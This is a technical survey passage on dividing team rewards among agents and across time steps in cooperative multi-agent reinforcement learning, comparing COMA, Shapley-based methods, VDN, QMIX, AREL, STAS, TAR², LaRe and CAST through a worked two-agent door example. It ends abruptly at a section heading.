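After (press, wait), the undivided return penalizes both agents equally, while COMA assigns almost all of the penalty to agent 2, which made the mistake. Agent 1's advantage for pressing, averaged over agent 2's choices, is 2 with either method, so agent 1 learns the same behavior with COMA but from a signal that varies less.

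Subtracting the baseline leaves the average policy gradient unchanged because the baseline does not depend on the action agent i chose. An agent's action probabilities always sum to 1, so the baseline's contributions to the gradient for different actions cancel on average. An older credit, the aristocrat utility, has the same form as COMA's advantage. Learners that estimated values from this utility faced a circular problem because the utility and the policy each depended on the other. Policy gradient methods avoid this problem because the baseline's expected contribution to the gradient is zero.

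With five agents and ten actions each, a critic with one output for every joint action would need 100,000 outputs. COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and has ten outputs, one for each action of the agent being evaluated. A single pass through the network gives all the values needed to apply the formula to that agent.

COMA holds fixed only teammates' actions in the same step. In the original two-step example, agent 2 acts after agent 1, so the critic averages over agent 2's future choice when evaluating agent 1's press. Under random play, this gives 2 for pressing and 5 for going through the open door, the same as RUDDER's redistributed rewards.

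The credits are also only as accurate as the critic's estimates. COMA trains on-policy, meaning it learns from episodes played with the agents' current policies. If agent 1 has almost stopped pressing, the critic gets little new data about what a press would achieve.

### The Shapley value

Credits that always add up to the team's reward come from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups divide what they earn. Let v(C) be the amount that a group, or coalition, C can earn without the other players. A player's marginal contribution to C is the increase in v when that player joins. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging this contribution over every order in which the players could arrive:

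Sh_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ].

The sum covers every coalition C without player i, |C| is the number of players in C, and n is the total number of players. The first bracket is the fraction of arrival orders in which exactly the members of C come before player i.

In the door example, an agent outside the coalition does its default action. Nobody earns 0, agent 1 alone earns −1, agent 2 alone earns 0, and both together earn 9. There are two possible orders:

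| Order of arrival | Agent 1's contribution | Agent 2's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| agent 1, then agent 2 | −1 | 10 |
| agent 2, then agent 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4 | 5 |

The shares sum to 9. The table also shows the difference rewards, 9 and 10, which are each agent's contribution when it arrives last.

Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to sum to the whole group's reward. Symmetry requires players who contribute equally to every coalition to get equal shares. The null-player axiom requires a player who never adds anything to get nothing. Additivity requires that if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of its shares in both. The door example is the sum of a game that gives a reward of −1 when agent 1 presses and a game that gives 10 if both agents do their part.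 Agent 1 gets the whole −1 and the agents split the 10 equally, which again gives 4 and 5. A later section takes up the separate question of whether shares that sum to the total also give agents the right incentives.

The computation needed for an exact Shapley value grows quickly with the number of agents. With ten agents, each can join 512 different coalitions, and with 20, each can join 524,288. A difference reward requires only one comparison per agent. In practice, researchers estimate the Shapley value by randomly sampling orders in which the agents join and averaging each agent's contributions.

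### SQDDPG: learning Shapley shares from samples

*Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to long-term values. Its algorithm, Shapley Q-value deep deterministic policy gradient (SQDDPG), replaces v(C) with the expected return from the actions of the agents in C. An agent's Shapley Q-value is therefore its average contribution to that return.

SQDDPG uses a network to estimate each marginal contribution directly, because learning a separate value for every coalition and then subtracting would be unstable. The network's input is the state and a list of all the agents' actions, with zeros replacing the actions of agents outside the coalition. For each agent, SQDDPG draws M coalitions with the probabilities in Shapley's formula and averages the network's outputs. The agent then adjusts its policy to raise this average.

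The network trains on the team's reward alone. At each step, the agents' Shapley Q-values should sum to the reward just received plus the discounted sum of their values at the next step, and training reduces the squared difference between the two. Training does not require the team to play with members missing.

This saves a great deal of simulation, but training constrains only the sum of the shares, so different divisions can fit the same data. In the door example, the network could estimate that agent 1 contributes 1 when it arrives first, instead of −1, and lower its estimate of agent 2's contribution after agent 1 by 2. The shares for (press, go) would then be 5 and 4, and the sums could still match all four returns. SQDDPG therefore enforces efficiency, but the data don't force its shares to satisfy the other three axioms.

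Wang and colleagues tested whether the learned credits reflected each agent's contribution in a task where three predators chase a prey. They assumed that a predator closer to the prey contributes more. Over 1,000 samples, the correlation between credit and closeness was 0.32 for SQDDPG and 0.13 for COMA. The relationship is real but modest. Closeness is also a rough measure of contribution, since a distant predator may be blocking the prey's escape.

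Their theory also assumes that two separate groups of agents earn at least as much together as they do apart. This holds in the door example but is doubtful in Traffic Junction, one of their test tasks. Cars there cross the same intersections and the team loses 10 points for a collision, so an additional car mostly gets in the way of the others.

### Value factorisation: VDN and QMIX

In value factorisation, each agent has its own network that scores its actions, and a formula combines the scores of the chosen actions into a prediction of the team's return. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues developed this approach in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) after finding that a central controller trained for two agents sometimes learned to use only one of them, a problem they called lazy agents. They illustrated it with a football team in which the weaker of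 two players learns to stop shooting because its attempts lower the team's results.

Their value-decomposition networks (VDN) use a plain sum,

Q_tot = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n),

where h_i is agent i's own history. Training compares Q_tot with the team's reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and passes the error back through the sum into every agent's network. No agent needs a reward of its own. After training, each agent picks its highest-scoring action, and together these choices also give the highest sum. Five agents with ten actions each then have only 50 scores to compare.

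A sum is a natural choice if the team's reward is a sum of parts that each depend on one agent. The reward in the door example doesn't have this structure. If all four outcomes are equally common, VDN's best fit matches the earlier least-squares fit from the actions alone. VDN still chooses to press and go, but it predicts 6.5 for that outcome instead of 9.

This kind of underestimate can lead to a bad decision earlier in the episode. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-step game in which agent 1 first chooses which of two games the agents play next. One always gives a reward of 7. The other gives 8 if both agents choose action B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. VDN's estimate for the best outcome of the other game was 6.51, so agent 1 chose the game with the guaranteed 7.

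QMIX, the method that Rashid and colleagues developed, replaces the sum with a mixing network. This network can combine the scores in complicated ways, but Q_tot must never fall when an agent's score rises:

∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i.

This condition, monotonicity, guarantees that each agent's best action by its own score is part of the best joint action. QMIX enforces it by keeping the mixing network's weights at zero or above. Other networks compute these weights from the true state, so how the scores combine can vary with the state. In the two-step game, QMIX learned the value of 8 correctly and chose the better game.

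QMIX can't represent the returns in the door example when the agents make a single simultaneous choice, because whether agent 1 should press depends on what agent 2 does. If agent 1's score for pressing is at least as high as its score for idling, monotonicity requires (press, wait) to be worth at least as much as (idle, wait), but their returns are −1 and 0. If the score for pressing is lower, (press, go) can't be worth more than (idle, go), but their returns are 9 and 0.

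QMIX may still make the right choice. If all four outcomes are equally common, the best monotonic fit ranks pressing above idling and gives (press, wait) and (idle, wait) the same value, −0.5. The other two values are exact, so the team presses and goes. But the fit depends on what the team has tried. If agent 1 presses half the time but agent 2 goes in fewer than about 1.2% of episodes, errors on the rare successes add less to the training loss than errors on the common failures. The best fit then ranks idling above pressing, so agent 1 idles.

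The original two-step version does not have this conflict, because the state includes the door's position by the time agent 2 acts. The mixing network can then give agent 2's score a large weight when the door is open and none when it is shut. According to *QMIX* (2018), which introduced the method, the problem arises when an agent's best action depends on what other agents do at the same time step.

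The individual scores guide each agent's choice, but they are not shares of a reward. In VDN, adding 100 to both of agent 1's scores and subtracting 100 from both of agent 2's leaves every team value and every decision the same. In QMIX, the scores need not sum to the team's value. Rashid and colleagues call them utilities because a score on its own doesn't estimate any expected return. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes VDN as a method that gives an agent credit according to how well its observation and action predict the team's return. That describes the differences between an agent's scores reasonably well, but it doesn't give their absolute level a meaning.

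### What each method requires

| Method | Credits for (press, go) | Do they sum to 9? | Needs a default action? | Needs a learned critic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 9 and 10 | no | yes, or removal of the agent | no, if a simulator or reward formula is available |
| COMA | 4.5 and 5 under random play | no | no | yes |
| Shapley value | 4 and 5 | yes | yes, or removal of the agent | no by definition, but SQDDPG learns one |
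| VDN | no fixed shares | scores sum to a predicted value | no | yes, as a sum of agents' scores |
| QMIX | no fixed shares | no | no | yes, with a mixing network |

Chen and colleagues call COMA and SQDDPG explicit methods, because a formula connects each agent's credit to the team's value, and they call VDN and QMIX implicit. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes difference rewards, which change the reward itself, from COMA and QMIX, which leave it unchanged and alter how the agents learn from it. A designer can therefore combine difference rewards with almost any learning algorithm, but COMA's advantage is meant for use in a policy gradient.

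None of these definitions of credit solves the problem of a late reward. Computing the difference reward for one action requires replaying the rest of the episode with that action changed, which means 375 replays for 15 agents over 25 steps. Replacing all of an agent's actions with defaults takes only one replay per agent, or 15 in total, but it gives each agent a single number for the whole episode and does not divide that number among time steps.

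The learned methods can be used with a reward that is zero until the end, but VDN, QMIX and SQDDPG then rely on bootstrapping to carry it back one step at a time, which causes the delays described in RUDDER's analysis. COMA trains its critic on a blend of estimates that use different numbers of future steps, which shortens the delay but adds noise. Researchers mostly developed these methods in settings that avoided the problem. SQDDPG's training rule assumes a team reward at every step, and Rashid and colleagues' StarCraft benchmark by default gives rewards for damage and kills during the battle.

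### Early attempts to combine agents and time

Two years after arguing that temporal and agent credit assignment are the same problem, Agogino and Tumer (2006), in *QUICR-Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, proposed an algorithm for both. The name stands for "Q Updates with Immediate Counterfactual Rewards". Hao Ren, in *Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi–Agent Systems*, writes the rule for agent i as

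Q_i(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t) − r(s_t with agent i absent) + max_b Q_i(s_{t+1}, b).

"Absent" means that agent i's part of the state becomes an absorbing state, which an agent never leaves. The first two terms are a difference reward, which divides credit among agents at the current step. The last term is the usual Q-learning estimate of the value of later steps, which assigns credit across time steps.

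Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Reinforcement Learning in Large Multi-agent Systems*, reported that the method worked with hundreds of agents and improved performance by up to 300% over ordinary Q-learning on grid tasks. In 2006 they reported gains of up to ten times over existing methods, and better results than Q-learning with single-step counterfactual rewards in a traffic problem.

The rule replaces only agent i's own part of the state, so it can miss the agent's indirect effects. Suppose the agents in the door example could see the hidden step rewards of −1 and 10. If the door's position isn't part of agent 1's state, removing agent 1 at step 2 leaves the door open. Agent 2 still earns 10, so agent 1's only credit is the −1 for pressing, and it learns to idle. Counting the door as part of agent 1's state fixes this, but someone has to know that it belongs there. With an episodic reward,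 the difference is zero at every step but the last, and Q-learning again has to propagate it back to earlier steps.

Devlin and colleagues combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping. A potential Φ(s) is a number that expresses how promising a state looks, and shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. They tried two combinations. "Difference rewards incorporating potential-based reward shaping" (DRiP) adds the shaping term to an agent's difference reward:

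D_i + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

DRiP needs a designer to supply the potential. "Counterfactual as potential" (CaP) instead keeps the full team reward and computes the potential automatically, as the reward the team would receive in that state without agent i:

G + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ(s) = G(s without agent i).

Potential-based shaping guarantees that CaP doesn't change the task's Nash equilibria, the joint policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone.

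In the beach problem, DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than plain difference rewards. Much of that speedup came from the designers' potential, which encoded the best possible arrangement by rewarding seven particular agents for going to each of four sections and the other 72 for going to the fifth. The grid task is a fairer test because its potential only encouraged agents to move away from the centre. On a 100 × 100 grid, the team's performance with DRiP was 196% higher than with difference rewards alone. In the beach problem, a poor potential that drew agents to slightly crowded sections lowered the final result.

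CaP beat the plain team reward in both tasks without advice from a designer. In the beach task, it did worse than the team reward with a hand-made potential when episodes had one step, but better when they had five. But CaP needs to evaluate G, the team's performance, during the episode. If G has no value until the episode ends, CaP's potential is zero in every earlier state, and it can't help with the steps before the last.

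### Which methods remain baselines

QMIX and VDN remain the reference points for value factorisation. *Heterogeneous Value Decomposition Policy Fusion for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2025) calls them the two most typical methods, and *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) starts from QMIX and removes only the monotonicity constraint. The mixing network can then represent the door example's returns, but its structure does not guarantee that the agents' individual best actions form the best joint action. *Beyond Monotonicity* hypothesises that after training the two will match anyway if the agents mostly choose the actions they currently score highest.

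COMA is still the usual example of counterfactual credit, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches it alongside newer algorithms. But *A Self-Evolving Default Action* describes COMA as performing poorly because on-policy training uses data inefficiently, and it criticises Shapley Q-values for needing a lot of computation. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats SQDDPG as the start of a line of work that includes Shapley Counterfactual Credits, designed to be more stable, and SHAQ, which is more likely to converge to the best joint policy. STAS also uses sampled Shapley values, but it divides the return over time first.

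Difference rewards are now also used in teams of language models. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) compared them with equal shares and sampled Shapley values, and recommended them as the default because they identified decisive turns more precisely and required less computation. But *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which applies Shapley-based credit to such teams, uses other language-model systems as its baselines.

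## Dividing a return across agents and time together

A designer could chain a method for each half of the problem, for example by using RUDDER to get a team reward for each step and then QMIX to assign credit among the agents. When Xiao and colleagues adapted RUDDER to teams for comparison, they joined all the agents' observations into one long input. The number of joint situations such an input can describe grows exponentially with the number of agents. A network that treats 15 identical agents as 15 unrelated blocks of numbers also has to learn the effect of agent 3 pushing a ball separately from the effect of agent 8 pushing it, even though the two are the same.

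Several methods published since 2022 train a single model to divide the return across both agents and time. The model takes as input a finished episode arranged as a grid, with one row for each step and one column for each agent. Each cell holds what one agent observed at one step and, in most of these methods, what it did. The model outputs one reward per row in some methods and one per cell in others, and a multi-agent algorithm learns from these rewards.

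### Attention over time, then across agents

AREL and STAS use attention, the mechanism behind the transformer networks in language models. Attention updates each item in a list with a weighted average of information from the items in the list. The network derives three vectors from every item, called its query, key and value. The score of item j for item i is the inner product of i's query and j's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

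weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_k exp(score(i, k)).

The new vector for item i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight.

AREL, the method of Xiao and colleagues, first turns each observation into a vector and adds a learned vector that marks the step's position in the episode. Temporal attention then updates each agent's vector for step t with information from that agent's earlier steps. All agents share one set of network parameters, so whatever the network learns from one agent's history applies to the others. Agent attention then updates each agent's vector with information from its teammates at the same step. The teammates' vectors already include information from their earlier steps, so the result for one agent at one step can depend on anything that any agent observed up to that step.

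In the door example, temporal attention passes information about the press from step 1 to step 2 within agent 1's column. Agent attention then passes it to agent 2's cell, where the model can combine it with agent 2's decision to go.

Applying attention over time and over agents separately takes less computation than applying it over both at once. For 15 agents and 25 steps, temporal attention computes 9,375 scores and agent attention 5,625, for a total of 15,000. Comparing all 375 agent-step pairs with one another would take 140,625.

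Temporal attention is supposed to exclude future steps, so that the credit for step t depends only on what had happened by then. Both AREL and STAS specify a mask with a 1 for every step up to t and a 0 for every later step. According to their published formulas, the network multiplies the scores by this mask before it applies the softmax. This gives later steps a score of 0, and because exp(0) is 1, they still receive positive weight. At the first of 25 steps, if the current step has a score of 2, the 24 future steps together receive 76% of the weight.

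The usual way to exclude an item is to set its score to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly 0. Both teams released code, which would work as intended if it masks this way, regardless of the printed formula. If the code follows the formula literally, information leaks backwards from the end of the episode, so the reward for a press could depend on whether agent 2 later went through the door. The trained agents still wouldn't get information they shouldn't have, because the reward model runs only during training.

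### AREL: one reward per step for the whole team

After the attention stages, AREL has a vector z(t, i) for each agent i at each step t. It merges the agents into one reward for the step:

r̂(t) = g₂( Σ_i g₁(z(t, i)) ),

where g₁ and g₂ are small networks. The order of the terms in a sum makes no difference, so swapping two agents leaves the reward unchanged. Xiao and colleagues give the example of two identical agents that must press two buttons at the same moment to open a door. It matters that an agent stands at each button, but not which agent stands where. With 15 interchangeable agents in 15 positions, the model treats more than a trillion arrangements as one case. For a team with several kinds of unit, AREL can add a learned vector for each kind, so that only units of the same kind are interchangeable.

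AREL therefore outputs one number for each step of an episode, and every agent receives the same numbers. Its agent attention helps predict the team's reward but doesn't produce a share for each agent, so the base algorithm still has to assign credit among agents. Xiao and colleagues used QMIX for this in StarCraft. In simpler simulated tasks called Particle World, they used a version of MADDPG, in which a central critic evaluates joint actions and each agent adjusts its own policy.

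The training loss has two parts:

L = E[ (1/T) (Σ_t r̂(t) − R(τ))² + ω (1/T) Σ_t (r̂(t) − r̄)² ],

where r̄ is the average of the episode's predicted rewards. The first part is the familiar least-squares fit to the return. The second penalises uneven rewards, as randomized return decomposition does, and so chooses among the many divisions that fit. Xiao and colleagues tried values of ω between 0.1 and 100 and got the best performance with 20. The learner then receives a mixture of the new reward and the original one,

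α r̂(t) + (1 − α) · 1[t = T] · R(τ),

where the factor 1[t = T] is 1 at the last step and 0 before it. They set the mixing weight α to 1 in Particle World and 0.8 in StarCraft.

A value of 20 makes for a heavy penalty, as the door example shows. Suppose that the model can tell which actions the agents took and has no access to the future, and that both agents play at random. These rewards then minimise the loss:

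| Episode | Return | Reward for step 1 | Reward for step 2 | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| press, go | 9 | 2 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| press, wait | −1 | 2 | 1.55 | 3.55 |
| idle, go | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| idle, wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After a press, going earns more than waiting, but the difference has shrunk from 10 to 0.91. The rewards no longer sum to the returns, and pressing and then waiting now looks much better than idling. With α = 0.8, the last step also receives a fifth of the true return, which widens the difference between going and waiting to 2.73.

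The penalty suits the door example poorly, since agent 2's choice at the last step decides so much of the return. It suits a task like Cooperative Push better, because the reward there builds up gradually. Xiao and colleagues found that performance in that task was much lower with ω set to 0, 1 or 10,000. Mixing in the original reward helped in one StarCraft battle, where the win rate was about 10% lower with α = 1 than with 0.5 or 0.8.

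Xiao and colleagues also argue that the penalty can't make the rewards completely uniform. If two episodes with different returns pass through the same situation, an even split would have to give that situation two different rewards. This argument depends on the mask, because a model with access to the whole episode could work out the return and output R(τ)/T at every step. Both parts of the loss would then be zero, and AREL would amount to an even split. In a sample episode that they plotted, the rewards were not uniform. Three agents had to cover three landmarks, and the predicted reward was higher when two agents near the same landmark moved apart.

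The reward model keeps training while the agents learn. In Particle World, it trained on 1,000 batches of 256 stored episodes after every 1,000 new episodes. The rewards it assigns to a stored episode can therefore change each time the learner reuses that episode. The episode's return never changes, so mixing it into the rewards keeps part of the learning signal fixed.

### STAS: a reward for each agent at each step

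*Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by She, Gupta and Kochenderfer, also uses a neural network to redistribute sparse and delayed rewards across time and agents. It trains the network with auxiliary losses, which are extra objectives added to the main one. Chen and colleagues recognize this work as an early attempt at the problem but consider it inadequate when the only reward comes after the last step.

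STAS stands for "Spatial-Temporal Attention with Shapley", where "spatial" means across agents. It first applies temporal attention to each agent's state and action at each step, much as AREL does. It then estimates a Shapley value for every agent at every step.

To estimate what agent i adds to a coalition C at step t, STAS computes agent i's attention over itself and the members of C, with a mask for everyone else. Like SQDDPG, it estimates the marginal contribution v̂_i(C, t) directly, and here the estimate is simply the result of the attention step. STAS repeats this for K sampled coalitions and averages the results:

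Φ̂(i, t) = (1/K) Σ_k v̂_i(C_k, t).

In their tests K = 3 did almost as well as K = 5, while a single sample gave worse and less stable results.

The published formula for this mask again multiplies scores by 0 or 1 before the softmax, so taken literally it doesn't remove an agent, because a score of 0 still gets positive weight. If an agent in a team of three joins an empty coalition and its score for itself is 1, its two absent teammates together keep 42% of the weight. A teammate with a negative score would gain weight by leaving the coalition. Unless the code sets masked scores to minus infinity, the average would mix the contributions of agents who are supposed to be missing into every estimate.

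A plain average also estimates the Shapley value only if the coalitions are drawn with the probabilities in Shapley's formula. An algorithm can do this by shuffling the agents and taking those who come before agent i, which makes every coalition size equally likely. Chen and colleagues describe agents joining one after another, but their formula for the average requires only that each sampled coalition exclude agent i. If the algorithm included each teammate independently with probability 1/2, every subset of teammates would be equally likely. The average would then estimate the Banzhaf value, another measure of each player's contribution, and the shares might not sum to the total.

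The two values are identical for two agents, as in the door example, but they can differ in larger teams. If twenty agents must all press their switches to earn a reward of 1, the Shapley value gives each of them 1/20. The Banzhaf value gives each 1/524,288, because an agent makes a difference only if the random subset contains all 19 of the others. With 15 agents, the shuffling method tests an agent as the last to join once in every 15 samples on average, while coin tosses do so once in 16,384. When K is 3 or 5, coin tosses would hardly ever test what an agent adds when all its teammates are present.

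STAS trains on the squared error between the return and the sum of all its outputs:

L = E[ (R(τ) − Σ_t Σ_i Φ̂(i, t))² ].

Chen and colleagues justify the sum by the efficiency axiom, under which Shapley values add up to what the whole group earns. But the axiom applies to shares calculated from a known value for every coalition, and STAS has no such values. Its outputs add up to the return only as closely as training has made them. If they sum to 8.4 in an episode that returned 9, STAS leaves the remaining 0.6 unassigned, whereas RUDDER would add it at the last step. The same loss would push the sum towards the return even if coin tosses decided which agents joined each coalition, so a good fit doesn't show that the shares are Shapley values.

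As with SQDDPG, the loss does not determine how the total is divided. In the door example, rewards of 4 for pressing and 5 for going can fit the returns just as well as rewards of −1 and 10. The division the agents get depends on the network's structure and the course of training.

The full algorithm alternates between playing and fitting:

1. The agents play an episode with their current policies and store it with its return.
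2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored episodes, and the reward model computes Φ̂(i, t) for every agent and step.
3. Each agent updates its policy on its own states, actions and rewards, using PPO.
4. After every M episodes, the reward model trains on stored episodes until its loss converges.

In step 3, each agent tries to increase only its own rewards, so the split between agents affects what they learn, unlike in AREL, where every agent gets the same reward.

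Chen and colleagues also tested STAS-ML, a variant that stacks several layers, each with one temporal and one Shapley module. Stacking lets the model represent more complicated interactions, but later layers combine estimates that earlier layers have already mixed, so the outputs lose what remained of their interpretation as Shapley values.

### TAR²: shares that add up by construction

When a method relies on a fitted sum, any guarantee about the resulting rewards depends on how accurately the model fits. Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues, in *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection to earlier methods and avoid the problem with a normalisation step. Their method, temporal-agent reward redistribution (TAR²), gives agent i at step t the reward

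r(i, t) = w(t) · w(i, t) · R(τ).

The temporal weights w(t) sum to 1 over the episode, and the agent weights w(i, t) sum to 1 over the agents at each step. A neural network produces raw scores for the agents and steps, and a fixed calculation turns them into weights. Suppose that for (press, go) the weights are 0.4 for step 1 and 0.6 for step 2, with all of step 1 going to agent 1 and all of step 2 to agent 2. Agent 1 then receives 3.6 and agent 2 receives 5.4, which add up to the return of 9. The shares would add up to the return even if the network were untrained, but the division would not be sensible.

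Any set of weights passes this test, so the sum of the final rewards doesn't indicate which weights are good. The network has to learn its scores from a separate training loss.

The weights lie between 0 and 1, so every nonzero share has the same sign as the return. That rules out some natural ways to divide the return in the door example. The original step rewards for (press, go) were −1 and 10, but TAR² can't give agent 1 a negative reward for pressing in an episode with a positive return. After (press, wait), it can assign the whole −1 to agent 2, but it can't also reward agent 1 for its correct choice. An episode with a return of 0 gives every agent 0 at every step, so TAR² never penalizes idling. Adding the same bonus to every return would change which of these divisions are possible, but not what the team should do. The restriction matters less in the StarCraft-style battles on which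 Kapoor and colleagues tested TAR², where the return comes from damaging and eliminating enemies.

TAR² also differs from AREL and STAS in deliberately using the end of the episode. Its weights depend on the agents' histories and actions both at step t and at the final step. Two football attacks may look the same at one step, but one ends in a goal and the other in a lost ball. A model that doesn't use the ending can only give that step the same average credit in both attacks, while one that does can give it a large share of the return in the successful attack.

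The drawback is that an agent's credit now depends on what its teammates did afterwards. If the model divides every return after a press equally between the two agents' actions, pressing earns 4.5 when agent 2 goes and −0.5 when agent 2 waits, whereas RUDDER gives pressing 2 in both cases. Pressing averages 2 under both methods, so agent 1 still learns to press, but from a noisier signal.

Alongside its reward scores, TAR²'s network learns to predict the action an agent took from the network's internal descriptions of the agent's history before and after the action, a task called inverse dynamics. The prediction would fail if these descriptions didn't show whether agent 1 had pressed the switch, so training pushes information about the agents' actions into the same descriptions from which the network computes credit. Kapoor and colleagues gave this extra loss a small weight, chosen from 0.001,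 0.01 and 0.05. They found that learning became slower or less stable when they removed the inverse-dynamics loss, the final-state input or the normalisation.

### LaRe: a language model chooses the inputs

AREL, STAS and TAR² have to learn from the returns which parts of an observation matter. The state of a simulated humanoid robot consists of 376 numbers, most of which are little help in telling whether the robot is standing up. In *Latent Reward*, Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a language model, GPT-4o, select and combine the relevant ones. In their method, LaRe, GPT-4o writes the code for this before training starts and, unlike the explanatory world model, never reads a finished episode.

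The prompt contains a fixed set of instructions, a description of the task and the meaning of each number in the state. GPT-4o writes several candidate functions, then uses them to write an improved one. LaRe runs this function on randomly collected states and actions and returns any error messages to GPT-4o until the code works. Without this check, none of the functions for a navigation task with six agents ran, and only 40% of those for the humanoid did.

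The finished function, φ, converts a state and action into a short list of performance factors, which Qu and colleagues call the latent reward. For the humanoid, the list averaged 5.6 factors, including height and stability. A small neural network, the decoder f, then turns the factors into a reward. LaRe trains the decoder by least squares on the returns:

L = E[ (R(τ) − Σ_t f(φ(s_t, a_t)))² ].

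For a team, it produces a separate reward for each agent at each step.

Qu and colleagues measured how closely individual inputs correlated with the hidden step rewards. In the six-agent navigation task, the average correlation was 0.02 for the raw observations and 0.50 for the factors. In a six-agent predator-and-prey task, the averages were only 0.01 and 0.12, so the quality of the factors varies considerably between tasks. Qu and colleagues also replaced the decoder with a plain sum of the factors, fitting only the sign of each. Even this version did better than learning from the undivided return, which shows that the factors themselves carry information about the reward.

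With fewer inputs the decoder should need fewer episodes, and Qu and colleagues prove a tighter error bound on the assumption that the true reward depends only on the factors. That assumption fails in the door example if the function returns whether agent 1 pressed and whether agent 2 went, but not whether the door was open. Least squares then has the same error of 2.5 as before. A language model would probably include the door's position if the task description mentioned the door. But LaRe's check catches only code that crashes, so a function can pass even if it omits something important. The decoder can't recover a missing factor, though it can learn to ignore a useless one. Qu and colleagues also restrict the method to states that come as labelled numbers, and leave images to future work.

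### CAST: individual rewards that do not simply add up

STAS writes the team's reward at each step as a sum of individual rewards. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) object in *A Causality-Inspired Spatial-Temporal Return Decomposition Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that team outcomes often arise from interactions, such as when a medic's support is essential to the attackers' success. Suppose the attackers do 10 points of damage alone and 16 with the medic's help, while the medic does none alone. Crediting healing with a fixed 6 points gives the correct total when they work together, but wrongly predicts 6 points of damage when the medic has nobody to heal.

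Their method, CAST, assumes that the return arises in three stages:

- individual reward: r_n(t) = f_n(C_n ⊙ s(t), a_n(t), noise)
- team reward: R(t) = Σ_n g_n(r_1(t), …, r_N(t))
- return: Q = Σ_t R(t), leaving out the discount factor.

The first stage gives each agent n a reward that depends on its own action and part of the state. The causal mask C_n has a 0 or 1 for each number in the state, and ⊙ multiplies each number by its entry, so a 0 removes that number from the reward function's input. Multiplication works here, unlike in the attention formula, because an input that is always 0 carries no information. In a navigation task, for example, a mask might keep an agent's distance to the nearest landmark and remove the speed of a teammate on the far side of the map. CAST learns the masks from data, and a person can read them to see which parts of the state affect each agent's reward. Where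 the true state isn't available during training, Zhang and colleagues use the agents' observations instead.

In the second stage, the functions g_1 to g_N together transform the individual rewards into N new numbers, which sum to the team reward. This transformation, or mixture, can be nonlinear, but it must be invertible, meaning the new numbers determine the individual rewards. If it leaves the rewards unchanged, the team reward is their sum, as in STAS.

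The door example with simultaneous choices fits this model. Let a be 1 if agent 1 presses and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if agent 2 goes and 0 otherwise. The individual rewards are a and b, and the transformation maps them to 10ab − a − b and b. The sum of the transformed rewards is 10ab − a, which is the correct return in all four cases. The transformation is invertible because the second value is b, and b and the first value together determine a.

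Dividing a return into a sum of agents' rewards is restrictive only if each agent's reward depends on its own action alone. In STAS, attention lets an agent's reward depend on its teammates' actions too, so the medic can receive a reward of 6 when there are attackers to heal and 0 when there are none. CAST's advantage over STAS is therefore smaller than it first appears, though CAST does give each agent a reward that doesn't fluctuate with teammates' choices in the same step.

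CAST has no access to the individual rewards, the transformed ones or the team reward for a step, so it infers them from the states, actions and returns. Its predictor is based on the variational autoencoder, a type of network that models the hidden variables behind observed data. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the masks can be recovered, but the individual rewards can be recovered only up to an invertible transformation, which may reverse their order. In the door example, an individual reward of −1 for pressing fits the returns as well as 1 does, because the mixture can compensate for the change of sign. An agent trained on that reward would learn to idle. Their argument that the recovered rewards are suitable for training therefore applies only when the transformation preserves the order.

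### From rewards to policies

| Method | Output | What ties the rewards to the return | Learner in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AREL | one team reward per step | a fitted sum, with a variance penalty | QMIX or MADDPG |
| STAS | one reward per agent and step | a fitted sum | independent PPO |
| TAR² | one reward per agent and step | normalised weights, exactly | MAPPO |
| LaRe | one reward per agent and step | a fitted sum | independent PPO |
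| CAST | one reward per agent and step | a fitted nonlinear mixture, summed over steps | separate learning by each agent |

In independent PPO, each agent runs its own copy of the algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the environment. It needs no mixing network because the reward model has already divided the credit among the agents. MAPPO adds a central critic that uses information from the whole team during training. TAR² therefore combines individual rewards with shared training information, and either could contribute to a good result.

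Qu and colleagues isolated the effect of dividing rewards among agents by testing a variant of LaRe that gives every agent the average of the agents' rewards at each step. This removes the division among agents but keeps each step's total the same. Performance dropped significantly in navigation and predator-and-prey tasks with 6 to 30 agents. However, they had modified these tasks so that each agent had its own reward at every step, and the return was the sum of those rewards. LaRe therefore had a correct division among agents to find, unlike in tasks like the door example, where the 10 behind the door belongs to neither agent alone.

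## Which divisions leave the best team policy unchanged

The team needs both agents to earn the reward of 10 behind the door. A method can assign that reward to agent 1, to agent 2 or partly to each, and still have the assigned rewards add up to the correct return in every episode. But the team learns to open the door under only some of these divisions, and under others agent 1 learns to stay idle. Which one happens depends partly on whether each agent trains on the whole team's rewards or only on its own.

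### One set of returns, many divisions

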